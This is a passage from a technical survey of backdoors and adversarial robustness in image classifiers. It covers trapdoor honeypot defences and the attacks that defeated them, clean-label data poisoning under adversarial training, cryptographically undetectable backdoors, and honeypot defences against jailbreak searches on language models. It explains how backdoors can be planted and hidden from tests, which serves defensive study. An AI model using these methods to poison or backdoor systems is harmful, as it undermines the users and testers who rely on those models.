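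On MNIST, an attacker who knew the trapdoor got past the basic defence nearly 90% of the time. When the detector used a random 5% of the neurons, that fell to about 40%. Extra trapdoors made little difference against this attacker. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signature, combining random neurons with extra trapdoors brought the success rate below 40%. Each figure comes from only 50 attacks, and a defence that lets through 40% of attacks is still weak. Shan and colleagues called the results preliminary and left stronger attacks to future work. Carlini did not analyse the amended version in his paper.

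Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini, soon tested the defence again in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). They attacked a CIFAR-10 network using the code and trained models that Shan and colleagues had released. With the detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate, 100% of the attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection, compared with the 2% originally reported. Their description of the defence includes randomly selecting neurons, so the result probably applies to at least part of the amended version. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the pictures evaded detection.

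In the same experiment, the trap itself still worked. Plain FGSM, which is not designed to evade the detector, cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector separated the adversarial images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.994.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense*, describe a different attack that does not require access to the network's weights. They altered pictures so that their internal features look like those of ordinary pictures in the target class. If an attacker can do this, the defender cannot detect the attack by comparing features with a signature, whichever neurons the defender chooses. They report that the attack circumvented several configurations and variants of the defence.

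DARCY, a version for text, had similar trouble. It plants several trapdoors in a text classifier to catch short word sequences that fool the classifier when an attacker adds them to almost any input. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) found sequences that make the attacked text look normal to the detector, and reported a drop of at least 40.8% in DARCY's detection rate.

### A backdoor meant to make the classifier robust

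AI-Guardian, a defence published in 2023, also relies on a planted backdoor but makes the bolder claim that the classifier's answers resist perturbations. Its trigger shuffles the classes in a secret way, so the network might classify a picture of a cat with the trigger as "truck". The server adds the trigger to every picture it receives, runs the network and reverses the shuffle to recover "cat". A perturbation computed without the trigger should then fail. The trigger is thus supposed to make the classifier robust, the opposite of its effect in AdvTrojan.

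Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered AI-Guardian's secret trigger and shuffle by querying the system, and cut its robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, which is no better than having no defence. Its designers acknowledged the break. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction.

Carlini had suspected the defence because its published results implied that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time. With that much freedom, an attacker can paste in a different object, so the low figure suggested that the original attacks had gone wrong. Attacking AdvTrojan with very large perturbation budgets would have tested for the same problem.

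### How a planted shortcut steers a test

Trapdoors show that whoever trains a network can influence which perturbations a robustness test finds. In a trapdoored network, the test mostly finds errors the defender planted, so it gives little information about the network's natural weaknesses, which are still present.

Running more of the standard attacks doesn't solve this, because all six ended in the trapdoors, including SPSA, which would have exposed ordinary gradient masking. Making an attack stronger in the usual sense can even make it easier to detect. When Shan and colleagues set the Carlini–Wagner attack to produce more confident errors, detection stayed between 97% and 100%, and it reached 100% at the highest settings. They suggest that such attacks are more likely to follow the strong shortcut. Only an attack designed to fool the classifier and escape the detector at once revealed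 how weak the system was. By contrast, AutoAttack needed no such adjustment to expose the networks that collapsed during fast adversarial training.

A classifier's resistance to perturbations computed on another classifier is also weak evidence of robustness. When Shan and colleagues computed perturbations on a clean network, no more than 3% worked on its trapdoored counterpart, although direct attacks on the trapdoored network nearly always succeeded. These were targeted attacks, which often transfer poorly even between ordinary networks, so the trapdoor may not be the only cause of the low success rate.

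Nor did Neural Cleanse find the trapdoors when every class had one, because no single class then stood out.

Trapdoors can also mislead other kinds of search. *Trap-MID* (2024) uses them against *model inversion*, in which an attacker searches for inputs that reveal a classifier's private training data. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) use them in language models, against attackers who search for a string of text that makes the model answer a harmful request. They fine-tuned three models so that the search drifts towards 100 rare word fragments. Strings that contain these fragments tend to produce harmless answers, and those that succeed are easy to recognise. Across five attacks, the defence reduced the average success rate from 53% to 8.27%, and only 1% of attempts succeeded without leaving a recognisable trace.

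Most of that improvement came from failed searches rather than from detection. Shan and colleagues' trapdoors cause real errors, which a tester would count, but many of Snare's don't. Some attacks stop early because the attack program counts a harmless answer as a success if it doesn't look like a refusal. A tester who ran these searches and then checked the answers would record few harmful ones, whether or not a better-directed search could find more. Du and colleagues report that Snare also withstood attackers who adapted to it, but Shan and colleagues had likewise reported that their trapdoors withstood the first adaptive attacks they tried.

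Honeypots can also make a model look less safe than it is. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, trained language models so that a successful attack tends to produce useless instructions, such as tapping the Ctrl key three times to build malware. Automated judges often rate these answers as harmful, so a count of successful attacks can overstate the danger. The method plants no backdoor, but like a backdoor honeypot, it changes what the attacker's search finds.

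## Adversarial training on poisoned data

With AdvTrojan and the honeypot defences, whoever trained the network also planted the backdoor. Users can avoid that risk by training the network themselves, but few also collect and check every training image. An attacker who gets images into the training set may still be able to plant a backdoor, even if the user trains for robustness.

The simplest poisoned pictures have wrong labels, and someone who looks through the data may notice a 3 labelled "7". In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. A picture of a bird with a small sticker in the corner is still correctly labelled "bird", so someone checking the labels would find no mistake. The attacker hopes the network will learn to treat the sticker as evidence for "bird" and later classify a dog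 with the same sticker as a bird.

Correct labels make the attack harder, because the network can learn to recognise birds without using the sticker. According to Abbasi and colleagues, clean-label attackers typically need more elaborate optimisation, often using a *surrogate*, a similar network that they train themselves. But *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a fixed trigger, given by a formula, which requires neither a surrogate nor any of the training data. It outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that also limit how much each picture changes.

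### Robust accuracy and backdoor success rise together

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested whether training for robustness makes clean-label poisoning easier or harder. They added a trigger to 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and kept the correct labels. The trigger was a patch in the bottom right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. They did not optimise the trigger, because doing so could have interfered with the adversarial training.

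They then trained two networks of the same design on the poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two data sets.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
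| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate from almost zero to about two-thirds. On CIFAR-10, it made the trigger work almost every time. The robust accuracy of 48.9% does not reveal the backdoor, because it is slightly above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. Unlike AdvTrojan's trigger, this one also works without an adversarial perturbation.

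Weng and colleagues tried two other defences, alone and combined with adversarial training. *Lipschitz regularisation* limits how quickly the network's output can change as the picture changes, and *denoising layers* smooth the network's internal features. Neither gave any real robustness alone. Combined with adversarial training, they mostly produced the same pattern as before. Some results with denoising layers fit that pattern less well, so backdoor success depends on more than robustness. On CIFAR-10, denoising layers alone gave a backdoor success rate of 99.6% and a robust accuracy of 0%. On MNIST, denoising layers with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% but a backdoor success rate of only 20.8%, close to the ordinary network's 17.2%.

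Certified training produced a similar result. *Interval bound propagation* calculates the range of values that each part of a network can take when every pixel can change within the perturbation budget, and trains the network so that the correct class scores highest across the whole range.

| | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% poisoned, ordinary | 99.4% | none | 36.3% |
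| MNIST, 5% poisoned, certified | 97.5% | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% poisoned, ordinary | 88.7% | none | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% poisoned, certified | 50.8% | 25.8% | 100% |

Weng and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 because at 5% the ordinary network's backdoor success rate was already 99.9%, leaving almost no room for an increase. These networks have a different design from those in the first table, so their figures are not directly comparable. The certificates are still valid because the trigger lies outside the budget they cover.

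*Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) also reports planting backdoors in robust models, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an average success rate of 96%. This confirms that robust models can have effective backdoors. It is weaker evidence for a trade-off, because backdoors can work just as well in ordinary models, as Gu and colleagues' did.

### Why robust training might favour a trigger

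To find the cause, Weng and colleagues compared *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's prediction. The adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would recognise, which agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust features. Weng and colleagues argue that the trigger is also a robust feature, which the attacker has tied to a single label. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot turn a black pixel white, so a high-contrast patch survives every perturbation used in training.

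An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the loss on a picture is

$$L=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-s}\big),$$

where $s$ is the total evidence for the correct class. A poisoned picture of a bird offers robust evidence of 1 and fragile evidence of 3, and a network that learns the sticker gains another 2.

| | $s$ without the sticker | Loss | $s$ with the sticker | Loss | Reduction |
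|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.018 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Adversarial training | 0.8 | 0.371 | 2.8 | 0.059 | 0.312 |

In adversarial training, the adversarial perturbation removes the fragile evidence and reduces the robust evidence to 0.8. Learning to use the sticker then lowers the loss about 20 times as much as in ordinary training, where the picture is already easy to classify without it.

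This reasoning applies best to clean labels. If the attacker labels a dog "bird", the picture doesn't match its label, so even an ordinary network must learn the trigger to fit the label. The published meta-review from NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, made a related criticism. It doubted that "trade-off" was the clearest description and suggested the narrower claim that robust models use different features, so they more readily pick up triggers that agree with the class label.

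### Triggers that people hardly notice

If adversarial training favoured only features that people recognise, it should not make a barely visible trigger more effective. Weng and colleagues tested several less conspicuous versions of their attack, including the channel trigger, which sets the blue values to zero in a small region of the picture.

| Backdoor success rate | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial |
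|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 64.1% | 99.9% | 3.9% | 65.4% |
| Watermark | 84.2% | 90.9% | 13.4% | 46.8% |
| Channel trigger | 33.5% | 72.4% | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| Smallest patch (1 pixel, or 7 by 7 on ImageNet) | 31.1% | 69.8% | 3.7% | 18.2% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% | 95.1% | 3.4% | 63.5% |
| Patch on 1% of pictures | 15.2% | 88.9% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

Adversarial training made every version of the trigger more effective, including the channel trigger. Weng and colleagues describe the channel trigger as a non-robust feature from a human point of view, and acknowledge that their explanation does not require triggers to be noticeable to people.

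The result is easier to reconcile with the explanation if "robust" has its mathematical meaning, which depends on the perturbation budget and not on human eyesight. Changing a blue value from 120 to 0 is 15 times the budget of 8. PGD cannot undo that change, so the channel trigger can be hard to see and still survive adversarial training. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that robust networks learn only what people recognise, but not against the simpler idea that they learn whatever the training attack fails to remove. A trigger that PGD could erase would test that second idea better.

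### Finding the poison and removing the backdoor

A user who suspects the data can look for poisoned pictures before training the final network. Weng and colleagues tried two detectors that each train an auxiliary network and examine its internal features. *Spectral signatures* removes the pictures whose features lie furthest from their class average. *Activation clustering* splits each class into two groups and removes the one that looks suspicious.

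The detection rate here is the share of removed pictures that were actually poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the detectors had a much lower rate against clean-label poisoning with adversarial training than against mislabelled pictures with ordinary training.

| Detection rate on CIFAR-10 | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, wrong labels, ordinary training | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
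| Spectral signatures, clean labels, adversarial training | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering, wrong labels, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Activation clustering, clean labels, adversarial training | 48.2% | 9.6% | 5.0% |

The clean-label detection rates look close to chance. If the poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, then 5%, 1% and 0.5% of CIFAR-10 amount to 50%, 10% and 5% of one class, and removing images from the target class at random would give almost the same detection rates.

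But the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training caused the decline, because the labels and the training method changed together. Inside almost any network, a dog labelled "bird" should stand out from real birds more than a bird with a sticker does, so the correct labels might account for the whole difference. Separating the two causes would also have required testing clean-label poisoning with ordinary training, or wrong labels with adversarial training.

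Removing the backdoor after training worked better. To repair a network, Neural Cleanse adds the trigger it has reconstructed to pictures with varied labels and trains the network further, so that the trigger no longer helps predict the label. This almost completely removed a simple patch trigger from both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but a complex watermark remained much more effective in the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the repair lowered the watermark's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in the ordinary network and from 92.7% to 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 96.3% to 39.8% in the ordinary network and from 49.7% to 4.0% in the adversarially trained one.

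Weng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could reconstruct the watermark fairly well from the robust network. That would make sense if robust networks rely on clearer features, but the labels again differed between the two conditions, so the comparison is less useful than the absolute result. An existing tool could remove most of the backdoor even after adversarial training had strengthened it, if the user thought to run it.

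### When the labels are wrong

Some evidence, however, suggests that adversarial training helps against backdoors planted with mislabelled pictures. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that it can defeat or reveal a backdoor if the changes it considers include the trigger. Suppose that the training set contains clean dogs labelled "dog" and triggered dogs labelled "bird". Adversarial training requires the network to label each clean dog "dog" after every permitted change, including the addition of the trigger, but the poisoned pictures require it to label triggered dogs "bird". No classifier can do both, so either training produces a network that does not respond to the trigger, or the loss stays high and the user has a reason to inspect the data.

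The theorem assumes that the user knows which kinds of trigger are possible, has enough data and can minimise the adversarial loss. Manoj and Blum note that this minimisation may be computationally intractable, and they leave open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep networks.

*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports experiments on MNIST with five levels of poisoning. With ordinary training, the trigger worked very reliably even when only 5% of the data was poisoned. With adversarial training, its success rate was between 0% and 5% at every level. The training error rose from 2% to 33% as the amount of poison increased, which is the warning sign that the theory predicts. Clean-label poisoning is unlikely to produce this warning sign, because the trigger and the label agree and the network can fit both.

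Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, reached a similar conclusion with a method related to adversarial training. For a small Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the worst loss that an attack can cause is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2,$$

so adversarial training roughly amounts to penalising large gradients. Granziol penalised the square of the gradient's size instead. He proved that this weakens poisoning in a simplified model of wide neural networks, and tested it on mislabelled data from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A stronger penalty lowered the backdoor success rate, but it always lowered clean accuracy as well. Random crops and flips of the training pictures made the penalty much more effective, although they were not an effective defence alone.

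These results show that making a classifier more robust does not always strengthen a backdoor. They do not contradict the main experiment of Weng and colleagues, which used correct labels and a trigger outside the training budget.

### How the budget and the trigger change the result

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) challenge the earlier findings most directly in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They adversarially trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data with a range of perturbation budgets. For a clean-label patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the backdoor success rate rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the success rate dropped to nearly zero and clean accuracy to about 70%. They therefore call the earlier findings "incomplete".

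The trigger's size does not easily explain the sudden drop, since a change of 16 steps cannot erase a high-contrast pattern either. The drop also matters little to a user who trains at the usual budget of 8/255, where both teams found that adversarial training strengthens a clean-label patch.

The kind of trigger matters more. When Gao and colleagues blended a faint cartoon across the whole image, adversarial training at only 4/255 cut the backdoor success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. That experiment used wrong labels, so it differed from the clean-label patch experiment in both trigger and labeling. But per-pixel adversarial training still failed against patches in another experiment with wrong labels, which suggests that the kind of trigger matters by itself.

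Gao and colleagues then tried *spatial adversarial training*, in which the attack moves pixels slightly instead of making them brighter or darker. It reduced the patch's success rate to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Random movements that lowered accuracy about as much left the success rate at 44.98%, so searching for harmful movements mattered. Against the blended cartoon, however, spatial training only lowered the success rate to about 80%. They argue that moving the pixels distorts a patch. More generally, adversarial training seems to weaken a trigger when the training attack can disrupt it.

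Combining the two kinds of training worked against all seven triggers tested on CIFAR-10. It lowered the average backdoor success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. The experiments measured only these two quantities, not robustness to adversarial examples. The combined training used a per-pixel budget of 2/255, so the resulting networks might not do well in a standard robustness test at 8/255.

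The researchers also tried to optimise poisoned images to work against adversarial training, but the backdoor success rate stayed below 3%. This is only weak evidence that no such attack exists, because the same method succeeded at most 48.68% of the time even against ordinary training, and the researchers suspected they had failed to solve a difficult optimisation problem.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) found a similar difference between faint changes and patches. In one experiment, the attacker slightly altered training pictures so that the network would misclassify one particular unmodified picture. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.97% to 77.80%.

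For patch triggers, Geiping and colleagues first searched for the most harmful patch at each training step, which hardly helped. A noisy checkerboard trigger still worked 62.70% of the time, compared with 69.89% without a defence, and a small logo worked about 80% of the time either way. Pasting in random pieces of other training pictures took less computation and was much more effective. Both triggers then worked only about 26% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. The researchers suggest that the search for a worst-case patch may have been too difficult.

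A faint trigger can work despite adversarial training. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an adversarial perturbation, computed to push many different pictures towards one class, as the trigger. They added it only to correctly labelled pictures of that class.

| CIFAR-10 network | Robust accuracy, before → after adversarial training | Backdoor success rate, before → after |
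|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.82% → 62.24% | 98.04% → 89.69% |
| VGG16 | 9.64% → 59.75% | 90.10% → 85.78% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.72% → 58.66% | 81.07% → 64.30% |

In this study, adversarial training somewhat weakened the backdoor, the opposite of what Weng and colleagues found, but the trigger still worked on most pictures. The attackers could also influence the training process and adjust the network's weights, so the results may overstate what an attacker could achieve by only poisoning an honest user's data.

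The trained ResNet18 assigned 89.69% of triggered pictures from the nine non-target classes to the target class, so it can have classified at most about 19% of all triggered pictures correctly. Yet its robust accuracy was 62.24%. Either the trigger was larger than the robustness test's budget, or PGD failed to find a perturbation within the budget that caused errors on most pictures.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies the trade-off mathematically. It considers backdoors used as *watermarks*, which let a model's owner prove that a copy came from them. Every learning task in its framework has at least one of the following: a watermark that others cannot remove, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every defender with comparable resources. Some tasks constructed in the paper allow both a watermark and a defence, so backdoors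 and robustness can coexist in principle. However, the theory has limited relevance to stickers because it requires triggered inputs that a defender cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.

### Poisoning that a robustness test does expose

Poisoned data can also damage robustness without a trigger. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a *stability attack*, in which the attacker slightly changes the training pictures to strengthen their fragile features and leaves the labels correct.

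Their analysis builds on the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, where each weak feature is shifted by 0.03 on average towards the correct label. An attack that moves each feature by 0.06 can reverse this shift, so adversarial training on clean data teaches the network to ignore the weak features. If an attacker first adds 0.06 to the shift in the training data, it becomes 0.09, and adversarial training can lower it only to 0.03. The features still look useful, so the network learns to rely on them. But the test data has the original shift of 0.03, which the same attack reverses.

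This failure supports the idea that adversarial training keeps whatever survives the training attack, whether or not it is trustworthy. In the example, a training budget of 0.09 would solve the problem. Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget is enough if training can minimise the adversarial loss.

On CIFAR-10, they changed every training picture by at most 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 at the same budget.

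| Training data and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned data, 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned data, 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The poisoned network is more accurate than the clean one on ordinary images, but AutoAttack reveals its loss of robust accuracy because the errors lie within the tested perturbation budget. Adversarial training at 14/255 restored the robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about eight percentage points.

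## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

AutoAttack could expose the stability attack, but other errors within the tested budget can be practically impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to design classifiers in which every input has a nearby adversarial example that only someone with a secret key can find. The proofs cover every efficient test, including those not yet invented, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem.

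Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company could secretly sell applicants a service that adjusts the last few digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier approves the loan. The researchers ask whether any test the bank could run would find such adjustments.

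### The key and the tester

Suppose that honest training produces a classifier $h$ with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. A dishonest trainer produces a different classifier $\tilde h$ together with a *backdoor key*, a piece of secret information. Anyone with the key can quickly turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\|x'-x\|\le\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x).$$

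Here $\gamma$ is the largest change the backdoor needs. If $\gamma$ is within a robustness test's budget, the test is supposed to cover $x'$. The key holder may compute a different change for each input, whereas AdvTrojan's trigger is always the same square.

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient tester can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$. A tester is any program $D$ that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it finds the classifier suspicious. The requirement is that the difference

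$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big|$$

is negligible. It must shrink faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power as $n$ grows, where $n$ is roughly the length of the secret. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A tester that rejects 5% of honest classifiers must therefore reject almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones.

A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient test can find it by submitting inputs and seeing the answers. *White-box undetectability* is much stronger, because the backdoor must stay hidden even from a tester who also has the classifier's complete design and weights. PGD needs the weights to compute gradients, so it might still find a backdoor that is only black-box undetectable.

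### A signature in the lowest bits

A simple way to hide a trigger would be to use a password. The trainer could pick 256 secret bits and build a network that checks whether they appear at certain places in the picture. But the network would have to contain the password, so anyone who inspected the weights could read it. Anyone who saw a few triggered pictures could also copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues start from a similar scheme and replace the password with a *digital signature*.

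A signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the private key can compute a tag for any message, and anyone with the public key can check whether a tag is valid. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing valid tags for many others. The backdoored classifier needs only the public key. It splits the picture into a tag $t$, one bit $y$ that selects the answer, and the remaining content $w$:

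$$\tilde h(w,y,t)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } t \text{ is a valid tag for } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An idealised example shows how small the change can be. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each stored as eight bits, and changing the lowest bit moves a value by one step out of 255. Suppose the attacker writes a 256-bit tag into the lowest bits of 256 values and stores $y$ in the lowest bit of one more. No value changes by more than 1/255, well under the usual limit of 8/255. About half the bits will already be right, so only about 128 values change.

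Suppose also that only one tag is valid for a given picture and answer. There are $2^{256}$ possible tags, or about $10^{77}$. A tester who tries $10^{12}$ of them at random has about a $10^{-65}$ chance of finding the valid one.

Following the gradient does not help either. A tag with 255 correct bits fails just as one with none does, so the loss can't be used to tell whether the search is getting closer. The valid tag is an extreme case of the isolated maxima that Mądry and colleagues could not rule out. Real schemes may need longer tags, and a forger could try something cleverer than guessing, so the proof relies on the security of the signature scheme instead of a count of possible tags. Any efficient method of finding an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ could also be used to forge a signature.

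This holds even if the tester has the weights. It also holds after the tester has seen many triggered pictures, because a tag valid for one picture is invalid for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*. For the same reason, Neural Cleanse would have no single pattern to reconstruct.

However, a tester who has the weights might notice that the network contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide in their basic design. They show that, for some signature schemes, the checker fits into a four-layer network that can run alongside a deep classifier without increasing its depth. The resulting network might look natural, but they don't prove that it would.

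### The argument about robustness tests

Undetectable backdoors limit what a robustness test can establish. The argument has four steps:

1. An honest training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples within the budget.
2. No efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one.
3. Suppose that an efficient attack could find an adversarial example in the backdoored classifier. It would find none in the honest one, because none exist.
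4. Running the attack would then distinguish the two classifiers, which contradicts step 2.

Every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient attack can find one. The classifier's exact robust accuracy is therefore 0%, although every efficient test gives the same result as it would for a robust model without a backdoor.

Real training methods fall well short of step 1, but the argument is easy to adapt. If an honest CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of 55% under AutoAttack, an indistinguishable backdoored one must score about 55% too. The backdoored classifier's true robust accuracy is 0%, so its score is a correct upper bound but a useless one. A stronger attack would not reveal the difference either, as long as it was efficient.

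Goldwasser and colleagues also describe undetectable backdoors as a significant roadblock to certifying that a classifier is robust. A certificate is valid only if the picture has no adversarial example within the certified distance. Every picture has such an example under the backdoored classifier, so a reliable certification method cannot certify any of them. If the method cannot distinguish that classifier from an honest one, it will almost never certify pictures for the honest one either.

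This part of the argument needs white-box undetectability because many certification methods, such as interval bound propagation, use the network's weights. If an attacker added a signature checker to a certified network, and its tags fitted within the certified budget, certification would have to fail, which would alert the user. The signature construction therefore defeats every efficient search for adversarial examples, but not every way of examining a network.

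### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from testers with all the weights. Their main example uses *random Fourier features*, a method that trains only part of a network. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ units, whose weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random numbers that never change. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$:

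$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one first picks a secret vector $k$, the backdoor key, and draws the weights so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −1.5. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of their sum, which flips the classifier's answer.

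Here is an invented network with two hidden units and output weights of 1:

| | $\langle g,x\rangle+b$ | Cosine before | $\langle g,k\rangle$ | Cosine after adding $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.809 | 2.5 | −0.809 |
| Unit 2 | 0.3 | −0.309 | −1.5 | 0.309 |
| Sum | | 0.5 | | −0.5 |

The tampering affects the weights only in the direction of $k$, where they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. In every perpendicular direction they follow the usual normal distribution. A tester who knew $k$ could see the layers at once, but finding them without $k$ is as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on the same kind of problem being hard.

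The dishonest trainer otherwise follows the agreed procedure on exactly the data the user supplied. Even a mathematical proof that the trainer had run the right program would not rule out the backdoor unless the proof also covered the source of the random numbers.

Another construction uses a hidden layer of *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The trainer makes the random weights slightly more variable along a secret direction that involves only a few input values. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the hidden layer's average output above the classifier's threshold. This backdoor can only turn negative answers into positive ones.

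### What the white-box proofs leave out

Both white-box proofs apply to networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. Most image classifiers have many layers, all of them trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive such training. The Fourier backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, which activates the backdoor on every other input. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

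Step 1 of the argument has a more serious gap, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not prove that honest Fourier networks are robust. They cite some evidence that random features make networks harder to attack. They also compare the size of the backdoor's change, about $d^{\epsilon}$ for an input with $d$ values and some small $\epsilon$, with a figure of about $\sqrt d$ for natural adversarial examples. But the theorems behind the $\sqrt d$ figure show only that a typical input lies within about $\sqrt d$ of the decision boundary, not that the boundary is never much closer.

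Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the Fourier construction than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation.

The outsiders' method must also work about as well on honest Fourier networks, because otherwise it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones. So honest Fourier networks are not robust to changes of this size, and the construction is not an example of a robust-looking classifier whose weaknesses nobody can find. The backdoor is still undetectable, but its key gives the holder no advantage over outsiders.

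The signature backdoor works with any training method, including a robust one, but someone who reads the weights carefully might find it. The Fourier backdoor is hidden in the weights, but only in networks that efficient attacks can fool anyway. The full argument, including the part about certificates, requires a single classifier that is robustly trained and has a backdoor hidden in its weights.

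### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it, but fine-tuning can leave a signature checker unchanged. The checker outputs "invalid" on every picture the user has, and small changes to its weights don't change that output, so the gradient with respect to those weights is zero.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can protect a whole network in this way. The attacker builds three copies of the network from units that output only 0 or 1, and adds a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so the gradient is zero everywhere and gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. A user who tried to fine-tune the network might become suspicious on finding that no weight had changed.

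Smoothing is more promising. As in Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing, the user runs the classifier on many copies of an input with noise of strength $\sigma$, but averages the outputs instead of counting votes. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse models whose output is a score between −1 and 1. If $\bar h$ is the averaged model, then for any two inputs

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

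This bound holds for every original model, even one that an attacker designed. In the 256-bit example, the Euclidean size of the change is at most 0.063 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, the change can move the averaged score by at most 0.48, so a score of 0.6 stays positive. The actual effect would be far smaller, because noise of this strength scrambles the lowest bits and almost certainly makes the tag invalid in every copy.

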